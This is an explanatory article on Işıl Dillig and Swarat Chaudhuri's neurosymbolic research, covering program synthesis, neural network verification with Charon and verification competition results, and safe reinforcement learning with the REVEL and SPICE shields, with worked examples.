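# Işıl Dillig and Swarat Chaudhuri's neurosymbolic research on trustworthy learned systems

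## Why combine programs with neural networks

Neurosymbolic programming builds learned systems from both ordinary program code and neural networks. The networks handle tasks that nobody knows how to write out as instructions, such as recognizing a car in a photograph, while the code handles tasks that people can state exactly, such as counting the cars. Işıl Dillig and Swarat Chaudhuri, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, have worked on this approach with their students, sometimes together and often separately. They combine it with techniques for generating programs automatically and for proving facts about them, because they want learned systems that a person can read, check and keep safe.

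### The two researchers and their joint papers

Dillig came to the subject from program analysis, the automatic study of what code can do when it runs. In an interview for UT Austin's *Computer Science Researcher Aims to Automate Software Development* (2022), she divided her research into reasoning automatically about existing programs and generating new ones from a description of what the user wants. She is a professor and leads the university's UToPiA research group. According to her own page, she also co-founded Veridise, a company that sells security services for blockchain software. In 2025 the programming-languages branch of the Association for Computing Machinery gave her its Robin Milner Young Researcher Award. In *Işıl Dillig Named 2025 ACM SIGPLAN Robin Milner Young Researcher*, Koba (2025) counts neurosymbolic programming among the techniques she has advanced.

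Chaudhuri's background is in formal methods, the mathematical study of whether systems behave as intended. His *Curriculum vitae* (2023) lists a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2007, teaching posts at Penn State and Rice, and a move to Austin in January 2020. *Swarat Chaudhuri’s Research Statement*, written around 2022, describes a method from 2010 that approximates a program by a smooth function, so that an optimizer can tune the numbers inside the program. Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward to train an agent's policy, the function that chooses its action in each state. From 2018, Chaudhuri and his collaborators developed programmatic reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a piece of code. He is now a professor at Austin, where he directs the Trishul lab, and NeurIPS's *Speakers & Panelists* (2025) also lists him as a Senior Staff Research Scientist at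 Google DeepMind.

The two had published nine papers together by September 2023. Four of them deal with memory safety, data transformation and robot controllers. The other five belong to the present subject:

| Year | Paper | Authors | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | λ² | John Feser, Chaudhuri, Dillig | Finding programs that transform data structures, from examples |
| 2019 | Charon | Greg Anderson, Shankara Pailoor, Dillig, Chaudhuri | Checking a trained network for robustness |
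| 2020 | REVEL | Anderson, Abhinav Verma, Dillig, Chaudhuri | Keeping an agent provably safe while it explores |
| 2022 | Bottom-up synthesis with angelic execution | Anders Miltner, Adrian Trejo Nuñez, Ana Brendel, Chaudhuri, Dillig | Finding recursive programs |
| 2023 | SPICE | Anderson, Chaudhuri, Dillig | Steering an agent away from unsafe actions while it learns |

The 2015 and 2022 papers are about searching for ordinary code, which is half of what a neurosymbolic learner has to do, and involve no neural networks. Anderson, the first author of the three safety papers, was a doctoral student of both professors and wrote a thesis called *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* before joining Reed College in 2023. Verma, who was Chaudhuri's student first at Rice and then at Austin, wrote his thesis on programmatic reinforcement learning and went on to Penn State. Dillig and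 Chaudhuri also shared a $1 million National Science Foundation grant for provably safe deep learning from 2019 to 2023.

### Basic concepts

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For example, a heater controller's specification might require the valve opening to stay between 0 and 100 percent at every room temperature between −10 and 40 °C. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification on every input the specification covers. An engineer could test the heater at a thousand temperatures and still miss a fault at another, but a proof covers every temperature in the range.

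One way to get such a proof is *abstract interpretation*, which runs a program or network on whole sets of inputs, using simple shapes that contain every possible result. Suppose the controller sets the valve to 50 − 1.5(*t* − 20) percent at temperature *t*. The analysis starts from the interval [−10, 40]. Subtracting 20 gives [−30, 20], multiplying by 1.5 gives [−45, 30], and subtracting that from 50 gives [20, 95]. This interval lies between 0 and 100, so a single pass proves that the valve setting stays within those limits for every temperature from −10 to 40.

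A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true. A sound verifier may still fail to prove a true property. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 1, *x* − *x* is always 0, but interval arithmetic bounds it by −1 and 1 because the intervals don't track that both terms are the same number. A sound verifier that uses intervals would therefore raise a false alarm when checking that *x* − *x* is 0.

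*Program synthesis* is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, which can be a logical formula or just a few input-output examples. From the examples [1, 2, 3] → [2, 4, 6] and [5] → [10], a synthesizer might produce a program that doubles every element of a list. Its designers limit the search with a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of task, and the synthesizer searches only programs written in it. A DSL for lists could offer arithmetic, an operation that applies a function to each element, and little else. The doubling program is very short in this language, and a program that deletes files cannot be written in it.

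A *neurosymbolic program* combines symbolic code with neural networks. In *Neurosymbolic Programming*, Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021) give the example of a program that detects whether a photograph shows a cat on top of a table. Neural networks find the cat and the table, and code checks that both are present and that the cat is on the table. The paper formally defines a symbolic component as one that has a symbolic implementation or at least a partial symbolic specification. A neural component is a differentiable black box, usually with more parameters than it needs, and nobody has specified in advance what it should compute. Learning a neurosymbolic program means finding its architecture (the discrete structure of the code) and then its numerical parameters, including the weights of any networks.

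### The case for programs

Dillig (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a keynote at the software engineering conference FSEN in April, presented the approach as a way to handle problems that need both perception and logical reasoning, with applications in image editing, data extraction and teaching robots by demonstration. She closed with recent work on ensuring that the synthesized programs are correct, as a route to "robust and reliable AI systems". She gave the keynote again in June at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages. Dillig has said little about AI in general. In *Meet our team*, an interview on the blog of her company, Veridise, she called AI both exciting and scary and gave WormGPT, a chatbot for malicious hackers, as an example of a worrying use. She has no known public statement on AI governance or catastrophic risk.

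Chaudhuri makes the detailed argument in three texts, none of which Dillig co-wrote. They are the research statement, the 2021 monograph he wrote with five colleagues from other institutions, and his 2025 handbook chapter *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, which has the same title as Dillig's keynotes.

The case for combining programs with neural networks starts with the networks' weaknesses. Programmers cannot debug a network as they debug code, because it is nearly impossible to tell which layers are responsible for which capability. Networks also lack specifications. A network that has learned to detect pedestrians contains no statement of what counts as a pedestrian, so an engineer who connects it to a braking system does not know what the rest of the software can rely on. Networks can also perform badly on inputs that differ only slightly from their training data. More testing is of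 limited help with this last problem because, as Chaudhuri and colleagues point out, strong statistical guarantees often need an intractable number of samples, and even then they do not cover inputs an adversary has picked from outside the training distribution.

Code is easier to inspect than a neural network, as an example in the monograph shows. PROPEL, a method that Verma, Chaudhuri and others published in 2019, learned to drive a simulated race car and produced a short program for the accelerator. The program uses two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is nearly in line with the track, the program sets a target of 0.45 for the engine-speed sensor, and otherwise 0.39. A standard feedback formula, the PID controller, then adjusts the accelerator to bring the reading towards that target. Anyone who knows what a PID controller is can see what this policy will do in a bend.

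Some learned programs are less clear. NEAR, a 2020 method from Chaudhuri's group and colleagues, searched for a program that labels "sniff" behavior in videos of mice. In Chaudhuri's reading, the program labels two mice as sniffing if they are close together, or if they are farther apart but their accelerations differ little. The program was right 87 percent of the time, against 89 percent for a recurrent neural network, which seems a modest loss. But the code contains nine fitted numbers, and the plain-English reading comes from someone who knows the DSL well. How readable a program is depends a good deal on who designed the DSL and who is reading.

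A DSL also lets people put knowledge into a learner before it sees any data. The monograph connects this with a standard result of learning theory, in which the number of training examples needed grows as

*n* = O( (complexity(*L*) + log(1/δ)) / ε² ).

Here *L* is the set of functions the learner may choose from, ε is the largest tolerated gap between a function's training error and its true error, and δ is the chance of exceeding that gap. A small language has low complexity, so fewer examples should be enough. However, the formula assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so it does not cover unfamiliar inputs, which were the original worry. For those, the hope is that a well-chosen language favors solutions that still work, as a loop written for lists of any length does. This must be tested and can fail. Chaudhuri concedes that the right specification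 for a domain is hard to construct and that an unnecessarily restrictive one hurts performance.

The other difficulty is the search. The number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length, and the learner may have to train networks to evaluate each candidate architecture. In 2025 Chaudhuri saw large language models as a powerful help because they can propose whole programs and may be able to turn informal requirements into formal ones, but he still called generating entirely new architectures a hard open problem. Experiments are needed to determine whether a search can find useful programs with a reasonable amount of computation. The research on λ², angelic execution and a later system called SmartLabel includes such experiments.

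### Why the verifier belongs inside training

Readable code helps a human reviewer, but for automatic proof it matters more that the code can be split into parts. Verification tends to be efficient when a program is small or when its structure lets the verifier check it piece by piece. Neural networks have neither property, and even simple questions about them are NP-hard, which means no known method answers them efficiently in every case.

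A neurosymbolic program offers a way around this. Take a policy with a network *g*, a simple piece of code *f* and a monitor that inspects each action before the agent performs it:

*h*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) if the monitor accepts that action in state *s*, and *f*(*s*) otherwise.

To prove *h* safe, the verifier can assume that *g* might output anything. It then only has to show that every action the monitor accepts is safe, and that *f* is safe whenever it takes over. A proof that holds for every possible *g* also holds for the actual network, so the verifier never has to examine the network's weights. This step follows from logic and needs no experiment. But the proof relies on a description of how the world responds to an action, and if that description is wrong, *h* may not be safe. The proof also doesn't show that the agent performs well. A monitor that rejected nearly everything would be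 safe but leave the agent with little but *f*.

There remains the question of when to verify. The obvious plan is to train first and check afterwards, and several early methods did that, PROPEL among them. If the check fails, though, the developer has no clear next move. Training again may produce another failure. Chaudhuri traces the trouble to the training objective: a learner that has never met a verification goal has no reason to end at a program that a verifier can approve. He wants the learning algorithm to query the verifier as it goes. In the monograph's notation the task becomes

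*f*\* = arg min *J*(*f*) subject to *f* ∈ *S*,

where *J* measures how badly a candidate does its job and *S* is the set of candidates that meet the safety requirement. When only the finished product matters, it is enough for *f*\* to lie in *S*. A robot that learns by moving around a real room needs more, because every policy it tries along the way can break something, so every one of them has to be in *S*.

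Chaudhuri's point is persuasive, and false alarms strengthen it. A sound verifier may fail to prove that a safe network is safe because the intervals grow too wide, as they did with *x* − *x*. Training against a verifier can favor networks that are easy to analyze. Ordinary training does not, though it may still produce verifiable ones. How often it does, and how much performance a learner gives up to stay within *S*, are empirical questions. The experiments with REVEL and SPICE provide evidence on the second.

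The practical obstacle is the amount of computation that verification requires. A training run may go through thousands of candidates, and in 2021 Chaudhuri and colleagues considered it infeasible to call a neural network verifier inside that loop. In 2025 Chaudhuri wrote that such verification had so far scaled only to fairly small models. REVEL avoids the problem by verifying symbolic code instead of the network. Chenxi Yang and Chaudhuri took a different approach in 2022, in work without Dillig. At each training step, their method analyzes only a sample of the paths through the program, turns the result for each path into a numerical safety score, and uses the gradient of that score to adjust the parameters. Charon, the earliest of the joint safety papers, tries to reduce the computation needed to prove properties of an already trained network.

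## Checking a trained network for robustness

A classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. *Local robustness* means that the network gives every input in a given region the same, intended label, so the region contains no adversarial examples. The region might be all images within a small distance of one test photograph.

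Charon is a tool for proving or refuting this property. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, define the property through the network's scores. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest one. For an intended label *K*, the margin at an input *x* is

*F*(*x*) = (score of *K* at *x*) − (highest score of any other label at *x*).

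The network is robust on a region *I* if *F*(*x*) > 0 for every *x* in *I*. One photograph with a known label is enough to state this property, so nobody has to write down what a pedestrian looks like. This makes robustness one of the few specifications available for image networks.

### AI² and its shapes

Charon builds on AI², a tool that Chaudhuri helped develop at ETH Zurich, without Dillig. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied abstract interpretation to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images and which earlier sound tools could not handle. In one example, an attacker may brighten any of 84 already bright pixels in a picture of a handwritten 8 by any amount. This allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different pictures, too many to test. AI² enclosed them all in one shape, passed the shape through the network layer by layer, and proved in a single run that every picture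 gets the label 8. The largest networks in the study had about 53,000 neurons.

The kind of shape, or *abstract domain*, determines what the tool can prove. Intervals don't capture any relation between neurons, which is also why they caused the false alarm for *x* − *x*. A zonotope is a many-sided shape, symmetric about its center, that represents each neuron's value as a linear expression in shared unknowns, so it can capture that two values rise together. AI² can also keep a limited number of separate shapes instead of merging them into one, which is more precise but takes longer.

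Keeping shapes separate helps with the ReLU, a function that most modern networks apply between layers to replace negative numbers with zero. The ReLU bends a set of values wherever the set crosses zero, and a single zonotope has to cover the whole bent set. Anderson and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1, where the intended label always scores at least 0.1 higher than the other. A single zonotope includes a point where both hidden neurons equal 2. No input produces that point, but both labels would score 1.2 there, so the proof fails with one zonotope, although it succeeds with two separate ones.

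AI² leaves the choice of domain to the user. It also cannot produce counterexamples, so after a failed proof the user does not know whether the network is not robust or the domain was too coarse.

### How Charon works

Charon chooses the domain itself and looks for a counterexample before it attempts a proof. Given a region and a label, it repeats four steps:

1. Search for a counterexample. Gradient descent moves through the region in the direction that lowers the margin *F*, and returns the lowest point it finds, *x*\*. If *F*(*x*\*) ≤ 0, some other label does at least as well as *K*, and Charon reports *x*\* and stops.
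2. Choose a shape, using what the search revealed about the region.
3. Try to prove the property with that shape. If *K* has the highest score everywhere in the final shape, the region is finished.
4. If the proof fails, cut the region in two and start again on each part. Proofs for both parts make a proof for the whole.

A small network from the paper is simple enough to check by hand. It has one input *x* and two hidden neurons:

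*h*₁ = max(*x* − 1, 0) and *h*₂ = max(2*x* + 1, 0).

The scores are 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ + 1 for label 0 and −*h*₁ + *h*₂ + 2 for label 1. At *x* = 0 they are 2 and 3, so the network picks label 1. (The paper misprints the first score as 1.)

Suppose the region is [−1, 1]. In this region, *h*₁ is always 0 and *h*₂ is some number *a* between 0 and 3. The scores are *a* + 1 and *a* + 2, so label 1's score is always exactly 1 higher and the network is robust.

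Interval analysis cannot prove this in one pass, because it gives overlapping ranges of [1, 4] for label 0 and [2, 5] for label 1. Halving the region helps only once *h*₂ varies by less than 1 within each piece. On [−1, 0] the ranges are [1, 2] and [2, 3], which still touch, so even that half must be divided further. The full proof takes 13 interval analyses and divides the region into seven pieces: [−1, −0.5], [−0.5, −0.25], [−0.25, 0] and the four quarters of [0, 1]. With a zonotope, one analysis is enough, because both scores use the same expression for *h*₂. That expression cancels when Charon subtracts one score from the other, leaving a margin of 1.

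If the region is extended to [−1, 2], the network is not robust, because at *x* = 2 the scores are 8 and 6 and it outputs label 0. Gradient descent could miss this counterexample. The margin, 1 − 3*h*₁, is flat for every *x* below 1, so a search starting at 0.5, the middle of the region, has no slope to follow. Cutting the region helps the search as well as the proof. If Charon cuts at 0.5, a search from the middle of the right-hand part starts at 1.25, where the margin slopes down towards the counterexample.

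### The learned policy

Anderson and colleagues saw no obvious rule for choosing shapes and cuts, so they had Charon learn one. Its *verification policy* takes four numbers: the distance from the region's center to *x*\*, the margin at *x*\*, the steepness of the network there, and the region's average width. It multiplies them by a matrix of learned weights. The results determine whether to use intervals or zonotopes and how many to keep side by side. They also determine whether to cut across the region's longest side or across the input with the most influence on *K*'s score, and how far from the center towards *x*\* to place the cut.

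The team tuned the weights with Bayesian optimization, a method for problems where each trial is slow and there is no gradient. It tries one setting, measures the result, updates a statistical model of how settings affect performance, and uses the model to pick the next setting. Here each trial meant running Charon on 12 robustness properties of a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The team scored each trial by total running time, counting any problem still unsolved after 700 seconds as 1,400 seconds. They then used the resulting policy on image classifiers, which they had not used in the tuning.

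A badly trained policy can waste time but, like the monitored network *g* in the previous section, cannot make a proof false. Every shape it can choose encloses all the possible results, and the pieces always cover the whole region.

### What Charon guarantees

Charon is sound, but its guarantee is slightly weaker for properties that it does not verify. Gradient descent may keep missing a counterexample, and Charon could then keep cutting forever. To prevent this, Charon stops the search when *F*(*x*\*) ≤ δ, where δ is a small positive number that the user picks. This makes Charon *δ-complete*, meaning that if it does not verify the property, it returns a point where the margin is at most δ.

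Such a point may be a false alarm. In the small network above, label 0's score doesn't reach label 1's until *x* = 4/3, so the network is robust on [−1, 1.33]. But the margin at 1.33 is only 0.01, so with δ = 0.02 Charon could report that point as a counterexample. A smaller δ makes false alarms rarer but may require more cuts.

The proof that Charon always stops relies on two assumptions. Each cut must shrink the region's diameter by at least a fixed factor λ < 1, and the diameter of the output shape must be at most a constant *C* times that of the region. If the original diameter is *D*, the output shape's diameter after *n* cuts is at most *C*λⁿ*D*. Eventually the shape is so small that the margin varies by less than δ within it. If the margin at *x*\* is above δ, it must be positive throughout the shape, and Charon's verification succeeds. Otherwise Charon returns *x*\*. The termination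 proof gives no useful limit on the running time. Even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and a region with that many dimensions can require an enormous number of pieces.

### The 2019 experiments

Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 602 brightening problems like the one with the handwritten 8. They used seven networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR, a set of small color photographs. One network was convolutional, and the largest of the others had nine layers with up to 200 neurons each. Each tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem.

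Charon solved 59.7 percent more problems than a version of AI² that kept up to 64 zonotopes, and 84.7 percent more than a single-zonotope version. Where both tools succeeded, Charon was 6.15 times as fast as the 64-zonotope version but only 1.12 times as fast as the single-zonotope version. The comparison is imperfect because the team had no access to the original AI² and had to rebuild it, though they used the same underlying software library for both tools. AI² also cannot refute a property, so every false property in the test set counted as unsolved for AI².

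The other two tools, Reluplex and ReluVal, could not handle convolutional layers, so the team compared them with Charon on the remaining 585 problems. Charon solved 16.6 times as many problems as Reluplex, which uses an exact solver, and 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, which splits regions by a hand-written rule. Charon solved every problem that ReluVal did. It also found counterexamples to 123 properties, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal none, which is good evidence for searching by gradient descent first.

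The evidence for the learned policy is weaker. On properties that were true, ReluVal solved between 35 and 70 percent as many problems as Charon, a gap the authors credited to the learned policy. But ReluVal also uses a different kind of shape, which could explain part of the gap. Testing a version of Charon with a fixed policy would have been cleaner. The comparison also left out DeepZ, a faster successor to AI² from the same Zurich group. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) had reported 97 percent verification accuracy for DeepZ on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, far more than Charon's fully connected networks had.

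### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The organizers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools, with α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, in first place. It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second. Neither Charon nor any of its 2019 rivals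 took part in either year.

The leading tools still alternate between bounding the outputs and splitting the problem, as Charon does. α,β-CROWN encloses each neuron's value between two linear functions and computes these bounds on graphics processors. Besides cutting the input region, it can split on a single ReLU, treating negative and positive inputs to that ReLU as separate cases. In each case the ReLU is a straight line, so the bounds get tighter. Splitting on a ReLU is useful for images, because halving the range of one pixel among thousands barely shrinks the input region.

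In 2025 α,β-CROWN achieved these results on five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 129 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 |

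The ACAS Xu results show the field's progress. When researchers first posed these problems, each took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 the time limit was 116 seconds. The method is also available in commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) shows MATLAB users how to do the same task.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is nearly two thousand times as large as the vision transformers, but some of its problems let only one pixel change. Transformers are harder to bound than simple networks with ReLUs because they combine more kinds of nonlinear operation. The success rates in the last three rows are lower than they would be on a random sample of images, because the benchmarks' designers had removed problems that a simple method could prove. Each remaining problem had a limit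 of 100 seconds, and the tool may have left a problem unsolved because it ran out of time, crashed or could not decide.

A tool's proofs can also be wrong. The developers of α,β-CROWN contributed 50 problems to the 2025 competition, each with a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of the problems, and CORA, which came fourth, reported proofs for 18. These errors are probably software bugs, since a sound method can still be implemented incorrectly. Rounding also causes errors, because many verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, while a network in use rounds at every step. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine and not on another. The organizers tightened the rules for 2026, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on how a particular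 machine runs the network.

### From robustness to safety

Even a flawless robustness proof is weak evidence that a whole system is safe. It covers only variations of one photograph, and a car will encounter many other scenes. Those variations can be tiny, as in MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark for indoor robots, where the camera shifts by about a hundredth of a millimeter. A poor classifier can also give stable answers. The two vision transformers in the competition label only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Whether a car stops in time also depends on its brakes and the rest of its software.

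Developers of verifiers reasonably reply that the same tools can prove other properties. The cersyve benchmark combines a controller, a model of the machine it controls, and a network that marks out safe states. The task is to prove, for every state within set bounds, that the marked states obey the safety limits and that the machine never leaves the marked states. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. It also settled 80 problems about the stability of a simulated drone, proving 68. Controllers like these have only a few inputs and at most a few thousand parameters, so the limits on network size matter much less than they do for images.

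One suggested use of a small verified classifier is to screen the messages that reach a larger network such as a chatbot, for example to recognize when a user asks whether it is a robot. Another benchmark, safeNLP, tests verifiers on such classifiers. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks the classifier on every list in a box. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these problems, but in 647 of them it found a counterexample rather than a proof. The proofs also don't cover the language model, so a new wording could produce numbers outside the box.

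The reply is therefore convincing for small controllers but much less so for image recognition, where nobody can specify every picture of a pedestrian. Even for controllers, the proof depends on the model of the machine. In the drone benchmark, that model is itself a small network trained to approximate the real physics. REVEL, the next joint project, addresses the problem that a learning agent's network keeps changing, and each new version would need its own proof.

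## Keeping an agent safe while it learns

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy to favor actions that bring high rewards in the long run. To find those actions, the agent has to try some whose results it cannot predict. A designer can add a penalty for crashing, but the agent learns from the penalty only after it has crashed. A crash is harmless in a simulator but expensive on a real robot. *Safe exploration* means training an agent so that every policy it uses during training is safe, as well as the final one.

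One way to do this is to have a monitor check each action, as in the policy *h* described earlier. If the monitor rejects an action, code called a *shield* takes over.

### Inductive invariants

The monitor needs a definition of safe states that excludes both accidents and states from which an accident is unavoidable. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. A train traveling at 20 meters per second with 10 meters left has not yet broken this rule, but it can no longer stop in time.

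The safe states are those from which the train can still stop. If its brakes slow it at a rate *B*, a train at position *x* with speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*B* to stop. The condition is therefore

*x* + *v*²/2*B* ≤ *e*,

where *e* is the end of the track. Suppose *B* is 1 meter per second squared. At 20 meters per second, the train needs 200 meters. If it first accelerates for one second at the same rate, it covers 20.5 meters and then needs another 220.5 to stop. The monitor should allow this only if at least 241 meters remain. Otherwise the shield applies the brakes.

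The set of states that meet this condition is an *inductive invariant* for the braking shield. It contains every state the train may start in and no unsafe state, and a train that brakes never leaves it.

### How REVEL works

In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) used invariants to protect agents controlled by neural networks. Their method, REVEL, handles continuous actions such as "accelerate by 0.37", while earlier verified shields worked only with small, finite sets of actions.

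REVEL requires an environment model *P*<sup>#</sup>(*s*, *a*), which gives a set containing every state that could follow action *a* in state *s*. REVEL's policy has the same form as the earlier *h*, with a network *g* and a shield *f*. The monitor now tests whether every possible next state lies in φ, an invariant for the shield:

*h*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) if *P*<sup>#</sup>(*s*, *g*(*s*)) ⊆ φ, and *f*(*s*) otherwise.

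(The paper uses *f* for the network and *g* for the shield.)

If the agent is in φ and the network's action passes the check, the next state is also in φ. If the action fails the check, the shield acts instead, and it never leads out of φ. Since φ contains no unsafe states, an agent that starts there stays safe whatever the network's weights are, so training can change them freely. The best tools of the time could not verify a single network from the REVEL benchmarks within half an hour, so verifying the networks themselves was not a realistic alternative.

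A fixed shield can be too cautious, because a small invariant excludes many safe states. REVEL therefore improves the shield during training, with a procedure adapted from PROPEL, the method that learned the race-car program. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) designed PROPEL, described in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, because gradient methods work well on networks but often cannot be applied to programs. PROPEL repeatedly adds a network's output to a program's, trains the network by gradient descent, and synthesizes a new program that imitates the sum. On the longest of five simulated race tracks, these programs crashed in 16 percent of training runs, compared with 92 percent for DDPG, a standard algorithm for training neural policies. PROPEL does not guarantee that its programs will avoid crashes, and on an easier track its median lap was slower than DDPG's, at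 94 seconds compared with 79.

REVEL starts with a shield that a person has written, along with an invariant that proves it safe. It then repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** Train a network to imitate the shield, and combine the two in the policy above.
2. **Update.** Improve the network by gradient descent. The shield and the invariant do not change, so every version of the policy is safe.
3. **Project.** Synthesize a new shield that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible, and prove it safe with a new invariant.

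Projection is the difficult step, because the new shield has to be a good imitation and easy to verify. REVEL's shields divide the states into regions and use a linear formula in each. To improve a shield, the algorithm splits a region in two and fits a new formula on each side. Before it adjusts a formula's parameters, it uses abstract interpretation to find a box of nearby parameter values that are all safe. If an adjustment goes outside the box, the algorithm moves the parameters back in. It then computes a new box around the new values, so the verifier examines only a small fraction of the possible formulas.

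Anderson and colleagues also proved a regret bound, which limits how much worse the shields are on average than the best possible shield. The bound grows with the noise and bias in the gradient estimates, the error in the projection step, and how often the shield intervenes, since the network learns nothing from an action it did not choose. Longer training shrinks only part of the bound, so frequent interventions can leave a gap that more training does not close. The theorem also makes a strong assumption for neural control, that cost is a convex function of the policy, meaning roughly that any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. The safety proof does not depend on this assumption.

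### REVEL's experiments

The team tested REVEL on ten simulated tasks. Four involved driving to a target within a speed limit, and three involved moving around an obstacle. The others were a pendulum, a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and adaptive cruise control. They wrote an environment model for each task by hand, using linear upper and lower bounds where the physics was nonlinear.

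They compared REVEL with DDPG, which received a penalty for each violation, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected number of violations below a threshold. DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rule in eight of the ten tasks. On the pendulum, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run. In these experiments, REVEL's proof ruled out such violations only for a fixed number of steps from any state in the invariant.

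Keeping the agent safe caused little loss of performance on most tasks. REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven and was slightly worse on two. But neither DDPG nor CPO had a hand-written model or a safe starting policy, so a fairer test of REVEL's learning procedure is to compare it with a version that keeps its original shield throughout. REVEL outperformed this version on four tasks, two by a wide margin. In the cruise-control task, the agent with the fixed shield braked early, while REVEL's agent closed the gap to the car in front faster and still avoided a crash.

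The proofs took most of the computing time. On eight of the tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87 percent of its time synthesizing shields, though it did so only five times per run. On one driving task, synthesis took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network. Synthesis took less than 10 percent of the time on the pendulum and cruise-control tasks, which had simpler safety rules.

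### How SPICE works

SPICE, presented in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022), learns a model from the agent's own experience, which replaces the hand-written one. The agent acts for ten episodes, SPICE fits a model to the recorded results, and the policy trains on 70 episodes simulated with that model. The shield uses the same model, so it improves as the model does.

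A *weakest precondition* is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. For example, if a program adds 1 to *x*, the weakest precondition for a positive output is *x* > −1. SPICE treats the environment model as the program. It starts with the requirement that the agent stay safe for the next *H* steps and works backwards, one step at a time, until it has a condition on only the current state and the planned actions.

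Suppose a car is traveling at speed 0.9, the limit is 1, and *H* is 2. An acceleration *a* changes the speed by 0.1*a* per step, and an unknown disturbance changes it by up to 0.01 in either direction. In the worst case, the two steps require

0.9 + 0.1*a*₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1, so *a*₀ ≤ 0.9;

0.9 + 0.1*a*₀ + 0.1*a*₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1, so *a*₀ + *a*₁ ≤ 0.8.

If the policy proposes *a*₀ = 1, the shield chooses the closest first action that still has a safe continuation, which is 0.9 followed by slight braking with *a*₁ = −0.1. The paper gives 0.8, which is correct only if the car cannot brake on the second step. The agent takes only the first action, and SPICE repeats the calculation in the next state.

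To keep this fast, SPICE replaces the learned model with a linear approximation around the current state, plus a margin for error. Finding the closest safe action is then a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. The safe space around obstacles is not convex, so SPICE divides it into convex pieces and requires the agent to stay in one piece for all *H* steps, which excludes some safe plans.

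The guarantee is a probability. Let δ be the chance that the learned model's prediction for one step is off by more than its error margin. If a safe plan exists at every step and the linear approximation is sound, the paper's first theorem implies that the agent stays safe for *i* steps, up to the horizon, with probability at least

(1 − δ)<sup>*i*</sup>.

For 95 percent safety over five steps, the model error rate δ can be at most 1 − 0.95<sup>1/5</sup>, or about 1 percent. The paper's formula for converting a safety target into an allowed model error does not follow from the theorem, and in this example it would permit an error rate of 98 percent. The theorem's guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With a 1 percent error rate over 100 steps, it guarantees safety with a probability of only 37 percent.

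### SPICE's experiments

The team tested SPICE on REVEL's ten tasks with a horizon of five steps. They compared it with CPO and with CSC-MBPO, a version of SPICE whose shield relies on a neural network that predicts danger. CSC-MBPO follows a method that Homanga Bharadhwaj and others published in 2021, but the original code was unavailable, so the team wrote their own. None of the three methods broke the safety rule on two of the driving tasks. On the other eight, they had the following numbers of violations during training:

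| Task | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle to the side | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle in the way | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road, 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Total | 13,727 | 8,181 | 4,607 |

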